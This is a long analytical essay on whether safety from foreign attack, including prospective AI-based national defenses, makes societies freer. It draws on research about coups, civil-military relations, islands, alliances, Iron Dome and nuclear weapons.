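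Israel was a democracy from its first election in 1949, when it had barely finished fighting its neighbors. Threat limited that democracy rather than creating it. Most Arab citizens could vote but lived under military government until 1966. Military service also gives some citizens unusual leverage. In 2023 thousands of reservists, including air force pilots, said they would stop volunteering for duty if the government weakened the Supreme Court. The defense minister publicly called for a pause, and after strikes and mass protests, Prime Minister Netanyahu postponed the main bills. Arab citizens, most of whom don't serve, lacked this leverage, as did Palestinians in the West Bank, who live under Israeli military rule and can't vote in Israeli elections.

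Finland adopted universal suffrage before it had an independent state to defend, so the need for soldiers can't explain it. Its parliament kept working through two wars with the Soviet Union, though it postponed elections until 1945. The Soviet threat did some lasting harm. During the Cold War, Finnish newspapers often avoided criticizing Moscow, and in 1973 parliament extended President Kekkonen's term by four years without an election, partly to reassure the Soviet government. Finland's institutions survived the threat, and its dependence on conscripts may have helped, but its party system and courts predated both.

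### Ukraine

Ukraine had around 900,000 people in its armed forces in early 2025, so it depends on its citizens more than almost any other democracy has in recent decades. It has also heavily restricted its politics. Martial law began on the day of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and parliament must renew it every 90 days. Ukrainian law bans elections under martial law, so Ukraine did not hold the parliamentary election due in 2023 or the presidential election due in 2024. The government suspended eleven parties that it linked to Russia, including the second-largest in parliament.

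Ukraine's main television channels merged their news into one joint broadcast, which left less room for criticism. Three channels close to former president Petro Poroshenko lost their places on the digital broadcasting network. Online journalists have been freer. In January 2023 they reported that the defense ministry was paying inflated prices for soldiers' food. A deputy minister resigned within days, and the minister lost his job later that year. V-Dem still scored Ukraine far below South Korea, Taiwan and Finland for 2025.

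Most Ukrainians seem to accept the delay in elections. In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology in late 2025, only about one in ten wanted a vote before the fighting stopped. But the political scientist Olga Onuch reported that support for democracy rose after the 2022 invasion, the opposite of what we would expect if fear simply made people want a strong leader. Wartime polls miss people in occupied areas and many refugees, and some respondents may be less frank than usual.

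In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law that put two anti-corruption agencies under the control of the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, and President Zelensky signed it the same day. The agencies had been investigating people close to the government. Thousands of people, including soldiers and veterans, protested in Kyiv and other cities. These were the largest protests against the government since the invasion. Nine days after the first vote, parliament restored the agencies' independence by 331 votes to none. That November, the agencies revealed a large bribery case at the state nuclear power company, and two ministers lost their jobs. Zelensky's chief of staff resigned after investigators searched his home.

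The government may have backed down so quickly partly because it needed soldiers. In 2024 it lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25, but it resisted American suggestions to lower it to 18, which would have been very unpopular. By late that year, prosecutors had charged more than 100,000 soldiers with desertion or leaving their units, so the army could not rely on force alone to keep people at the front. Drones now do some of the infantry's work, but Ukraine still badly needs people.

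However, Ukraine also depends on other countries' money. European governments objected to the law at once, and the European Union held back part of a payment. Ukrainians also knew how to protest effectively before Russia's full-scale invasion, since mass protests had overturned an election in 2004 and forced out a government in 2014. If European money mattered most in 2025, the same protests might have failed in a country that could pay for its own defense.

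## What happens inside a state when danger from outside falls?

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the United States lost its only serious rival. The political scientist Michael Desch thought American civilian leaders then found their generals harder to control, not easier, as they should have if Lasswell was right that danger gives soldiers power. In 1993, for instance, President Clinton wanted to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces, and the country's top officer, Colin Powell, publicly disagreed. Clinton settled for a compromise that let them serve only if they kept their sexuality secret.

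### Armies without a foreign enemy

Desch (1999), in *Civilian Control of the Military*, judges control by who prevails when officers and civilian leaders disagree. He argues that this depends mostly on threats from other states and threats from inside the country. Internal threats matter most when they endanger the army's own budget, independence, unity or survival.

| | High external threat | Low external threat |
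|---|---|---|
| **Low internal threat** | Good control (United States and Soviet Union in the Cold War) | Mixed (United States and Russia after it) |
| **High internal threat** | Poor (Germany in the First World War, France during the Algerian war) | Worst (Argentina, Brazil and Chile under military rule) |

Desch thinks a foreign enemy tends to bring leaders to power who understand defense, and makes them quarrel less among themselves. It also gives officers something to prepare for other than politics. Officers need public support to fight a large war, and an army that has recently shot at its own citizens won't have it. If the enemy is at home, a united army becomes dangerous, because its officers may agree that the government is the problem.

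Where neither external nor internal threat is high, Desch expects friction but seldom a coup. Politicians and officers are each divided among themselves, so most disputes are between alliances that each include soldiers and civilians. How easily civilians can control the army then depends largely on its doctrine, meaning what it plans and trains for. An army that still prepares for foreign wars should be easier to control than one that has taken up policing.

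Desch tested this on 23 periods in the history of eight countries, many of them in places where Lasswell's theory should have done well. But good civilian control is not the same as liberty. The Soviet Union gets the best rating because its generals obeyed the Communist Party, which also ran the censorship and the prisons. Desch also says an assertive legislature can weaken civilian control by diluting the executive's authority, but by the definition of "liberal" used here, such a legislature is an improvement. Some of the trouble he found after the Cold War may therefore have been Congress recovering powers it had given up.

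His ratings of threat are also open to question. He puts Argentina under low external threat from 1976 to 1982, although it nearly went to war with Chile in 1978 and went to war with Britain in 1982. He then puts Argentina and Brazil under high external threat from 1982, shortly before the two began cooperating on nuclear energy and Argentina settled its border with Chile. Someone who reversed these ratings would conclude that civilians gained control in Argentina as the danger fell.

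### The long peace in Latin America

Latin America is the best place to study the effects of a long peace. Its countries have fought few wars against each other since the nineteenth century, and the worst of these, between Bolivia and Paraguay, ended in 1935. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Centeno argued that the scarcity of wars is one reason the region's states stayed weak. Rulers paid for their short wars with loans and customs duties, so they never had to build the tax offices that Tilly described in Europe. With little to do at the borders, armies came to see enemies at home, among the poor, indigenous people and the political left.

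McDougall's review essay, *States and War in Latin America*, compares Centeno's book with one by Fernando López-Alves. Both writers think that many Latin American states are weak, and López-Alves describes their presence in the countryside as "feeble", but they reach quite different conclusions about the cause. So it isn't settled that the lack of war caused this weakness.

By 1977 soldiers ruled or propped up the government in eight of the ten Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of South America. This fits Desch's worst case, since there was hardly any foreign danger and much fear of guerrillas and communists. But that fear also had causes other than quiet borders. The Cuban revolution of 1959 alarmed officers across the region, and the United States trained many of them to fight insurgents.

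Elected governments had replaced nearly all these regimes by 1990, while the risk of war between states stayed about as low as before. Low external threat therefore can't explain both the dictatorships and their end. Desch can reply that the internal threat had changed, since by then the armies had crushed most of the guerrillas. But in his theory, the internal threat is largely what officers believe it to be. Chile's generals thought that an elected socialist president endangered the country. If their belief counts as the threat, the theory comes close to the claim that armies seize power when they think they should.

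### Why would a general stay loyal?

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who seizes power must then face the same foreign enemy, and that the old reasoning about threats and coups overlooks this. That reasoning is that an army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, so more danger from outside should mean a bigger army and a greater risk of a coup.

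In their mathematical model, a ruler decides how strong an army to give a general, who then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever ends up in power must face the enemy. Suppose the general values ruling the country at 100 points and his present job at 25. He gets nothing if a coup fails or the enemy wins, and attempting a coup always subtracts 30 points. His army is four times as strong as the ruler's palace guard, which gives a coup an 80 percent chance of success.

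| | Weak enemy | Strong enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that his army beats the enemy | 80% | 50% |
| Value of staying loyal | 25 × 0.8 = 20 | 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 |
| Value of a coup | 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 − 30 = 34 | 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 30 = 10 |

The general seizes power if the enemy is weak and stays loyal if it is strong, which agrees with Desch. But a ruler who knows the enemy is weak can give the general a weaker army. If that army is only twice as strong as the guard, the general does slightly better by staying loyal. When the ruler always knows how serious the danger is, the model has no coups in either safe or dangerous times.

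Coups happen when the general knows more than the ruler about the enemy's strength. A ruler who overestimates the enemy provides a large army, and the general, knowing the enemy is weak, uses it against her. If she underestimates the enemy, she provides a small army, which stays loyal but may lose the war. When danger falls, the army may notice before the ruler does, which makes a coup possible. That could easily happen with automated defenses, since the officers who run them would know how well they work, and few others would.

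McMahon and Slantchev suggest that a ruler and her generals disagree more about threats as peace goes on, because no fighting reveals the truth, so coups should become more likely the longer peace lasts. This is an extra assumption, and the opposite seems just as plausible, since after fifty years of peace both sides may be quite sure that nobody is going to invade. "External" in their model also means any threat from outside the government, including a rebellion, so the loyalty they describe doesn't depend on a foreign enemy. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) points out that an army can also betray a ruler without a coup, by standing aside while a popular uprising removes her.

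A ruler might even want a foreign enemy as a way to keep her army loyal. In *Protecting the State*, McMahon (2015) found that rulers in an extended version of the model will deliberately make the danger worse, but only when they are unsure how serious it is. He found some support for this in records of pairs of quarrelling states between 1950 and 2001.

### A promise the army can believe

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, reach a similar conclusion about new democracies by a different argument. In their model, a rich elite builds an army to hold down the poor majority. If democracy comes anyway, the new government inherits that army and has little use for it. The government can offer the soldiers good pay, but they expect it to dismiss them as soon as it is able to, so they may seize power while they still can.

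A foreign threat changes this, because the government can't disband the army while another country might invade. Soldiers can then expect their pay to continue. In the model the government can prevent a coup only if

*γ ≤ [(1 − β)(1 − β(1 − λ)) ÷ βλ] × [w ÷ (w − a)]*

Here γ is the chance that a coup succeeds, and λ is the chance that the foreign threat disappears in any given year. Soldiers earn w under military rule and would earn a as civilians, and β is how much they value next year's income compared with this year's.

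Suppose soldiers earn twice as much under military rule as they would in civilian life, and value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. If the threat has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, the government can keep the army loyal even when a coup would have a 64 percent chance of success. If the threat has a 50 percent chance of ending each year, the government can keep the army loyal only when a coup would have at most a 24 percent chance of success.

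McMahon and Slantchev object that nobody can disband an army overnight, so the soldiers' continuing ability to stage a coup should itself keep the government paying them. Argentina's experience also suggests governments can manage the risk of a coup. After 1983 its elected governments cut military spending heavily and settled the border with Chile. Parts of the army mutinied four times between 1987 and 1990, but democracy survived. Costa Rica went further and abolished its army in 1949. It has been a democracy ever since, while the armies of Guatemala and El Salvador, which elites had built to control the poor, set up military dictatorships.

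### Wars and long rivalries

The evidence on coups partly supports these theories. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during a long war between states. They think war closes off many of the ways plotters normally organize.

War and lasting danger seem to have opposite effects on the risk of a coup. In *International Conflict, International Security Environment, and Military Coups*, Kim (2018) separated acute threats, such as wars and armed clashes, from the chronic threat of living in a hostile neighborhood. Acute threats were associated with fewer coups, and chronic threat with more. In *External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes*, Kim (2019) found that countries with territorial rivalries or claims were more likely to have a junta, in which a group of senior officers rules together. He found no such link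 for rule by a single strongman.

Kim and Desch agree that foreign danger unites an army, but Desch thinks a united army focused on a foreign enemy will stay out of politics. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, argues that years of danger give officers money, independence and unity, which make it easier for them to seize power. Pakistan fits Kim's argument much better than Desch's. Its generals have always worried about India, and they have repeatedly seized power.

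An AI shield that made attacks fail but left the neighbor hostile might give a country few wars and a permanent rivalry. In Kim's results, that combination has the most coups. But the rivals of the countries he studied could still hurt them, so the pattern may not hold for a shielded country. Established democracies also rarely have coups under any conditions. The political scientist Ekim Arbatli notes that there are still few empirical studies of the foreign causes of coups.

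### Weaker states and divided parties

Peace might also weaken the state itself. In *War and strong states, peace and weak states?*, Desch (1996) argued that the world wars and the Cold War had made states larger and more cohesive, and that the years after 1991 might be a "threat trough". He expected some states to break up and many to stop growing or to shrink a little.

Some states did break up when the threat from outside faded. Yugoslavia, which had feared a Soviet invasion since 1948, fell into civil war as that fear vanished. But it also had a foreign debt crisis and leaders who stirred up ethnic hatred, so the loss of an enemy was at most part of the cause. Czechoslovakia split peacefully, and both halves are now democracies. A state can therefore lose some of what Mann called infrastructural power, or even half its territory, without its people becoming less free.

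A state that grew strong because of danger may stay strong after the danger falls. In a sample of all states from 1945 to 1999, Gibler and Miller found that countries whose land was claimed by a neighbor had a much lower risk of civil war, and that the risk fell further in the years after the claim. They take the further fall as evidence that the state had grown stronger, since fear should have been fading by then. If so, Finland or South Korea could become safe without much risk of falling apart. A poor state that had never needed to tax its people or govern its countryside would lack that strength, so a shield might protect it from its neighbors and still leave it unable to protect its citizens from gangs or warlords.

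In a 2021 study, the political scientist Rachel Myrick found little sign that foreign threats bring America's two parties together. She used speeches in Congress, decades of opinion polls and an experiment in which people read about a threat from China. How politicians and voters responded depended mostly on how divided they already were. These findings count against the belief, held by many Americans, that the end of the Cold War set the parties against each other by removing a common enemy. The timing counts against it too, since the parties in Congress had been moving apart since the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was still a threat.

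Even if threats did unite parties, that would not clearly be good for liberty, since in Gibler's theory such unity is how leaders gain power. Division could also harm liberty, because voters who hate the other party may forgive their own leader for ignoring the courts. Myrick's results suggest that AI defense would not do much to unite or divide the parties.

### What safety does for dictators

A dictator who no longer has a foreign enemy loses an excuse for repression. Artabe and colleagues found that external threat goes with more repression, so a safer dictatorship might jail and torture fewer people. Its opponents would then find it easier to organize.

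Eastern Europe in 1989 is a dramatic example of people becoming freer when an outside danger fell. Soviet troops had crushed reform in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear they would not do so again, the region's communist governments fell within months. This case is unusual because the foreign threat kept the dictatorships in place. Most dictators don't depend on a neighbor's army to stay in power, so we shouldn't expect them to fall when a neighbor becomes harmless.

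Danger has also brought down many autocracies. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Randolph Siverson and Gary Woller studied wars between 1816 and 1975 and found that governments that lost were more likely to fall to violent opposition at home. In July 1974 the Greek junta backed a coup in Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island, and the junta gave up power within days. Argentina's rulers lost the Falklands War in June 1982 and held free elections sixteen months later. But Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991, crushed the uprisings that followed and ruled for another twelve years.

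Defeat can also reduce soldiers' role in politics without making a country freer. In *Conflict, Generations, and Long-term Change in Civil-Military Relations*, the political scientist Peter White (2017) counted the officers in national cabinets and state councils and found that their numbers fell for long periods after crises that ended in defeat or stalemate. He thinks failure strengthens officers who believe an army should stick to fighting, and that their influence returns years later when the lieutenants of the lost war become generals. After Israel defeated Egypt in 1967, civilians took over most of Egypt's cabinet, but the country remained a dictatorship.

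Fear of losing a war can also bring reform. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856 and freed its serfs in 1861. It lost to Japan in 1905, and during that year's revolution the tsar agreed to an elected parliament. By 1907, with the war over and the revolution beaten, he had changed the election law to keep most of his opponents out of parliament. Historians still argue over whether military competition with the West pushed Gorbachev into his reforms or a nuclear arsenal made him feel safe enough to try them.

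The political scientist Seva Gunitsky looks at the whole international system instead of single countries. He argues that sudden shifts in power among the strongest states, such as those of 1918, 1945 and 1991, set off waves of regime change, because the winners can impose their system on others, reward those who adopt it or inspire imitation. The waves don't all favor democracy. Communism spread after 1945, and fascism gained when the Depression discredited the democracies in the 1930s. Many of the democracies that appeared after 1918 were gone within twenty years. If he is right, and good defenses made such shifts rarer, both democracy and its rivals would have fewer chances to spread quickly.

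Foreign danger may even make it easier for generals to leave office. According to *International Conflict, Military Rule, and Violent Authoritarian Breakdown*, military rulers facing a crisis at home are more likely to hand over power peacefully if the country also faces a foreign threat, since any new government will still need the army. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues uses much the same reasoning. Generals in a safe country have more to fear from giving up power, so they might fight harder to keep it.

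How much AI defense would help dictators depends on the kind of defeat it prevents. The Greek and Argentine juntas fell after failed ventures abroad, without being conquered, so better defenses at home would not have saved them. Such defenses could save a ruler from the kind of invasion that overthrew Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979 and Saddam Hussein in 2003. Invasions like these have seldom led to liberal democracy. West Germany, Italy and Japan are the famous successes, but Uganda had a disputed election and then a civil war, and Iraq also fell into civil war.

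## Have societies shielded from attack become freer?

Some countries have already had something like the safety that AI defense is meant to provide. Their enemies stayed hostile but could not easily hurt them, because mountains, the sea, a strong ally or a weapon protected them. If this kind of safety makes societies freer, it should show in their history.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, thinks security from attack makes societies freer. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues for speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people, as opposed to those that make it easier to attack them. He expects this would save lives and make wars less destructive. He also thinks most people overlook a political benefit, which is that open governments that respect freedom do better where defense is easy.

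His main example is Switzerland. Its provinces, called cantons, hold much of the power, voters decide major questions by referendum, and many Swiss people don't know who their president is. He thinks a country run this way survived among stronger neighbors partly through clever politics and partly because of its mountains. He also cites the hill peoples of Southeast Asia, who kept their independence in rough country for centuries. He puts the Eurasian steppe, open grassland with few natural barriers, at the other extreme. He takes a similar contrast between sea powers and land powers from the historian Sarah Paine. Switzerland and the island states are both easy to trade with and hard to invade, and he considers that combination ideal.

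Hamilton and Hintze said much the same about Britain. Buterin adds that technology can protect countries as geography does. In the 2024 interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he says the way to get better governments is to make more of the world as hard to invade as mountain and island countries are.

He has a second argument that doesn't depend on geography. Groups are fairly good at rewarding things they like, but when they decide whom to punish, they often produce mob justice, so even very democratic organizations tend to leave such decisions to a small board. If technology prevents the harm, nobody has to decide whom to punish. Better computer security gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers, and faster vaccines give them less reason to pursue people who spread a disease. The same reasoning might apply to a foreign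 enemy, since a country that can stop sabotage at the power station has less reason to watch everyone who might attempt it.

Buterin qualifies his argument by saying he especially wants tools that let people defend themselves "without reliance on large centralized actors". *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) separates two scales, one from attack to defense and one from large groups to small ones. A solar panel and a national network of interceptors are both defensive, but a household can own the panel, while only a state is likely to run the network. Buterin considers missile defenses less neglected than things like satellite internet, local power and local food, which help people get through a war without long supply chains. He also warned in the interview that military technology can easily end up in a very different war from the one that inspired it. He does not go as far as predicting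 that state-run AI air defense will make a country freer.

### Mountains and grassland

Some Swiss people gained rights because the country's defenses failed. Switzerland's mountains did not keep out French troops, who took Bern in March 1798 and abolished the old confederation. Until then, a few families had governed Bern, and the city had ruled the people of Vaud, around Lausanne, as subjects. Vaud later became a canton with the same standing as Bern.

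In the Second World War, the Swiss army planned to retreat to the Alps if Germany invaded, abandoning the lowlands where most people lived. The mountains and a large citizen army probably helped to deter an attack, and Germany also found Swiss banks, factories and rail tunnels useful. But Switzerland still centralized power. In August 1939 parliament let the seven-member Federal Council govern by decree, and the government censored the press. Some decrees stayed in force for years after the war. In 1949 a referendum to restore direct democracy passed with less than 51 percent of the vote.

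Women could not vote in Swiss federal elections until 1971. In 1989 a parliamentary inquiry revealed that the federal police had built up about 900,000 secret files, in a country of fewer than 7 million people. Switzerland remains one of the most decentralized democracies in the world, which partly supports Buterin's argument. But its mountains did not prevent emergency rule or mass surveillance, and voters could end the emergency rule only because they already had the right to call a referendum.

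Buterin takes his account of upland Southeast Asia from the anthropologist James Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed*, which argues that many hill peoples descended from people who had fled taxes, conscription and slavery in the valley kingdoms. They grew root crops, which they could leave in the ground, hidden from tax collectors. The historian Victor Lieberman has argued that Scott overstated how much flight from the state shaped hill life. Scott ended his history around 1950 because roads and aircraft were by then letting governments into the hills.

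Even if Scott is right, the hills protected people from governments that wanted to rule them. A state's AI defenses would be like the Alps, which protected a government along with its people. The government would control the interceptors, so citizens could not use them to protect themselves from it.

Other mountainous countries have been much less free. Nepal was never a colony, and one family, the Ranas, ruled it as hereditary prime ministers from 1846 to 1951. In communist Albania, also mountainous, Enver Hoxha's government built roughly 170,000 concrete bunkers against an invasion that never came, while running one of the most repressive dictatorships in Europe. The bunkers were purely defensive, but seeing them near their homes reminded people every day that they were supposed to expect an attack.

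The steppe supports Buterin's argument somewhat better. Moscow faced slave raids by the Crimean Tatars across its open southern frontier. The historian Richard Hellie argued that the state let its cavalrymen bind peasants to their estates partly because it relied on those cavalrymen. But the steppe nomads often chose their leaders in assemblies, and dissatisfied followers could leave. Poland, which also lay on an open plain, kept its elected kings and a powerful parliament of nobles until its neighbors divided it up.

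### Islands

Congdon Fors (2014) found in *Do island states have better institutions?* that island states tend to be more democratic and have a stronger rule of law, even after adjusting for other differences between countries. Small countries also did better than large ones. An earlier working paper, *Island Status, Country Size and Institutional Quality in Former Colonies*, reported the same pattern. In 2020 Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, classed 37 percent of African countries as "not free" but none of the continent's five smallest island states.

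Safety from invasion is only one possible reason why small island states might be freer. *Islands and despots* (Baldacchino 2012) reviews several others. In a small population, voters often know their politicians personally and tend to share a language and culture. Many island states also inherited their parliaments and courts from Britain at independence. Many islands are small, safe and former British colonies, so any of these explanations could account for their freedom.

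Baldacchino also doubts that small islands are as free as they look. One leader can dominate an island for decades while elections continue, and a parliament may approve whatever he wants. The government is hard to avoid because it is involved in almost everything. People who break with the local religion, party or way of life risk ostracism, and many emigrate. None of this would show up in an index of how fair elections are. However, his evidence comes mostly from individual islands, and he doesn't show that they are less free than mainland countries of the same size.

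Japan had one of the longest periods of safety from attack by sea. For two centuries before American warships arrived in 1853, foreigners did little more than raid its outlying islands. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled throughout, made travel abroad a capital crime for Japanese people, persecuted Christians and held regional lords' families hostage in the capital. After the Americans came, Japan's government became more centralized, but it also adopted a constitution and, in 1890, opened an elected parliament. Foreign threat seems to have done more than safety to open up Japanese politics, although few people could vote and the emperor kept most of the formal power.

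Madagascar scored low on Artabe and colleagues' measure of external threat, yet its army helped remove a president in 2009 and took power itself in 2025. That fits Desch's view that armies without a foreign enemy are harder to control.

### Protection by an ally

An alliance is more like AI defense than a mountain is, because governments create it, it starts on a known date, and someone must maintain it. The members of NATO, the alliance between North America and much of Europe, promise in Article 5 of their treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

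In *External Threat and Democracy* (2006), Gibler and Sewell applied Gibler's theory to the former Soviet republics. They argued that NATO had reduced the threat to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Ukraine and Moldova, which let democratic and decentralized governments survive there. Republics under high threat stayed autocratic or returned to autocracy.

Later events have weakened part of this argument. Ukraine and Moldova never joined NATO, and Russia seized Crimea eight years after the article appeared. The three Baltic states did join, Russia hasn't invaded them, and they are still liberal democracies. But some former Soviet republics that faced little external threat became dictatorships. Belarus was Russia's closest ally when Alexander Lukashenko took control of its courts and parliament in the 1990s. Turkmenistan declared itself permanently neutral in 1995, had no serious enemy, and became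 one of the most closed countries in the world.

Reiter (2001), in *Why NATO Enlargement Does Not Spread Democracy*, found no correlation across the alliance as a whole between membership and the spread of democracy, either during the Cold War or after it. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO in 1949 and stayed one until 1974. The Cato Institute's *NATO's Worrisome Authoritarian Storm Clouds* lists military rule in Turkey in 1960 and 1971 and in Greece from 1967. According to the NATO Association of Canada, the alliance never threatened to expel either country, because their military contribution mattered too much. The United States was similarly tolerant of allies in Asia, where President Carter overlooked Ferdinand Marcos's electoral fraud in the Philippines in 1978 and the South Korean government's crackdown on student protesters in 1980, according to an analysis in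 The Washington Post.

After the Cold War, NATO attached more conditions to joining. It published criteria in 1995 and set up a program in 1999 to prepare applicants, seven of whom joined in 2004. Political Violence At Glance's *Why NATO Enlargement Was a Good Idea* (2016) says the alliance got new members to shift authority over the armed forces from the executive to parliaments and defense ministries, and trained officials and officers to accept outside supervision. It adds that Article 5 weakened nationalist politicians, who had relied on stories of their nation as a victim, but concedes that this was not enough in Poland and Hungary. Barany, in *Europe Moves Eastward*, similarly lists a guarantee of security, a general influence on politics and advice on specific policies. Of these, automated defenses would supply only the security.

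The European Union also set conditions, which reached much further into courts, minority rights and economic policy. The political scientists Paul Poast and Alexandra Chinchilla tried to separate the EU's influence from NATO's by comparing when each country democratized with when it joined. According to *Evaluating NATO enlargement* (Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson 2020), they found that the prospect of EU membership was the main cause of democratic progress, while NATO mainly helped civilians gain control of the armed forces.

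The two influences are hard to separate. The Baltic states joined NATO in late March 2004 and the EU on May 1, RFE/RL reported, and they had spent years preparing for both. The EU might also have been slower to admit countries that nobody had promised to defend. But most of the reforms came before 2004, while the countries were still trying to join. If protection had been the main cause, we would expect the largest gains after it became official.

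Membership conditions also have much less effect once a country has joined. Hungary's government weakened the courts and the independent press after 2010, while the country belonged to both NATO and the EU. The NATO treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, argue that whether allies keep their promises depends on geopolitical circumstances, not shared values. If so, a government that becomes less democratic has little reason to fear losing its protection.

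Supporters of enlargement can point to the years between the world wars, when these countries had no such guarantee. CEPA's *NATO Has Nurtured Europe's Better Self* counts nine successful coups between 1918 and 1939 in the countries that later joined from Central and Eastern Europe. But these countries also faced the Depression and disputed new borders, and there was no European Union. Poland had a defensive alliance with France from 1921, yet Marshal Piłsudski seized power there in 1926.

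### Rockets and interceptors

Israel is the closest existing parallel to AI defense. Armed groups in Gaza began firing rockets at southern Israel in 2001, and the rockets' range grew over the following years. In a 2014 study, the political scientists Anna Getmansky and Thomas Zeitzoff compared national election results in places inside and outside that range. The comparison was close to a natural experiment, because the range didn't depend on how people in each town voted. The threat of an attack was enough to raise the right-wing share of the vote by 2 to 6 percentage points in places within range.

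That is good evidence that danger changes how people vote, but a vote for the Israeli right is not necessarily a vote against liberty. Right-wing parties promised a harder line on security, and some of their leading politicians at the time strongly defended the Supreme Court.

Israel's Iron Dome system, which shoots down short-range rockets heading for populated areas, made its first interceptions in April 2011. The Israeli military says it stops about nine in ten of the rockets it targets. If rockets push voters to the right, we might expect Iron Dome to have moved some of them back. Little research seems to have isolated its effect on elections, and doing so would be difficult. By 2014 rockets from Gaza could reach well north of Tel Aviv, so millions of Israelis came within range at about the time they gained protection, and sirens still sent them to shelters.

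Israeli politics did not become steadily more liberal behind the shield. Netanyahu's right-wing and religious coalitions governed for most of the years after 2011. In 2018 parliament passed a law declaring that only the Jewish people have a right to national self-determination in Israel. V-Dem stopped classifying the country as a liberal democracy after the government's campaign against the Supreme Court in 2023.

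One event, however, suggests that protection from attack may help. In May 2021, groups in Gaza fired more than 4,000 rockets in eleven days and killed about a dozen people in Israel. A month later, an independent Arab party joined a governing coalition for the first time. The coalition would probably have been much harder to form if the rockets had killed hundreds. It lasted about a year, and the government that followed was the most right-wing in the country's history.

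Iron Dome seems to have had a clearer effect on decisions about war. Israeli officials credited it with letting them avoid a ground invasion of Gaza in 2012, because there were few Israeli deaths to avenge. Israel did invade in 2014, largely to destroy tunnels that Hamas had dug under the border, which Iron Dome could not stop. That year Amir Peretz, who had pushed Iron Dome through as defense minister, called it a stopgap and said that only diplomacy would bring real quiet. On October 7, 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets while its fighters broke through the border fence, and the attackers killed about 1,200 people.

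### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons count as a shield here because they can deter an attack, though they can't stop one. Of the nine states that have them, the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel hold competitive elections. Russia, China and North Korea are dictatorships, and in Pakistan the army has great power even under civilian governments. This protection has not made all of these countries freer.

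Some countries became less free soon after their first nuclear tests. India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, and in June 1975 Indira Gandhi declared an emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Pakistan tested its first weapons in May 1998, and its army seized power in October 1999. The emergency and the coup had mainly domestic causes, but having the bomb evidently did not prevent them.

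North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2013 Kim Jong Un announced that nuclear weapons would let the country put more of its resources into the economy. This resembles the hopeful argument that a cheap deterrent makes other military burdens unnecessary. But in 2020 the government made distributing South Korean films and television punishable by death. Although foreign armies had become less dangerous to the regime, it was still just as threatened by information that might make its own people want to live differently.

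Other writers think nuclear weapons concentrate power. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* that when one person can order the killing of millions within minutes, citizens and legislatures have lost their say over war. An American president can order a launch without anyone's consent. Secrecy adds to this concentration of power. In 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb without telling Parliament or the full cabinet.

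These are serious losses of control, but they haven't spread through the rest of government as Hintze thought a standing army's influence did. French presidents have sole authority over France's nuclear weapons, and they still lose elections and back down when workers strike. Like Hintze's navy, a nuclear missile is of no use against people at home. As Krasner argued, nuclear weapons may even have helped the United States to do without a much stronger state. An AI shield could have a quite different effect if the system that watches for drones can also watch citizens.

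### Ending a dispute or holding it off

The best evidence that safety makes countries more liberal comes from disputes that ended, such as those in Gibler and Tir's study of agreed transfers of territory. A shield leaves the dispute in place. Karreth and colleagues found that democracies failed more often under a high threat to their land, even when the threat was latent. A good shield could leave a country under that kind of threat, with little fighting but a lasting claim to its land.

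A supporter of AI defense could reply that these researchers had no way to measure how good each country's defenses were. People may fear a territorial claim much more if the claimant could take the land than if it plainly couldn't. This objection is reasonable, and existing studies can't answer it, but it depends on citizens knowing that the defenses work. A government that wants to keep its powers has reasons to say they might fail.

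A shield also costs more to maintain than a settled border. The border needs customs officers and an occasional survey, while the shield needs crews, spare parts and secrecy for as long as the enemy remains hostile, and new designs whenever the enemy finds a way around it. *Democracy, external threat, and military spending* (2021) found that democracies facing no significant external threat spend much less on their militaries than other countries do, but that the difference disappears under threat.

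Israel has tried both settling with an enemy and defending itself against one. It made peace with Egypt, its most powerful enemy, in 1979. Military spending fell from more than a fifth of national income in the mid-1970s to 5 or 6 percent in the 2010s, although economic growth and the collapse of the Soviet Union also contributed. The dispute with the Palestinians continued, and Israel contained it with walls, raids and interceptors until 2023. Egypt regained the Sinai peninsula and no longer had to fear its strongest neighbor, but the settlement did not prevent its rulers from keeping an emergency law in force from 1981 to 2012.

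South Africa's apartheid government secretly built six nuclear weapons, while at home it governed under a state of emergency for much of the late 1980s. In 1988 an agreement provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola and for Namibia, which South Africa had occupied, to become independent. President de Klerk then had the weapons dismantled. In February 1990 he legalized the African National Congress, and in 1994 all adults could vote for the first time. When he revealed the weapons in 1993, he gave the 1988 agreement as a reason South Africa no longer needed them. But years of revolt and sanctions did far more to end apartheid, and the agreement at most made this easier.

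West Germany is the strongest case that protection from attack helps a society become freer. Its borders were in dispute for decades, and a huge Soviet army was stationed across them. It became a solid liberal democracy anyway, protected by NATO's guarantee and by American, British and French troops stationed there. Those same allies had occupied the country after 1945 and overseen its new constitution, so their protection came with conditions from the start.

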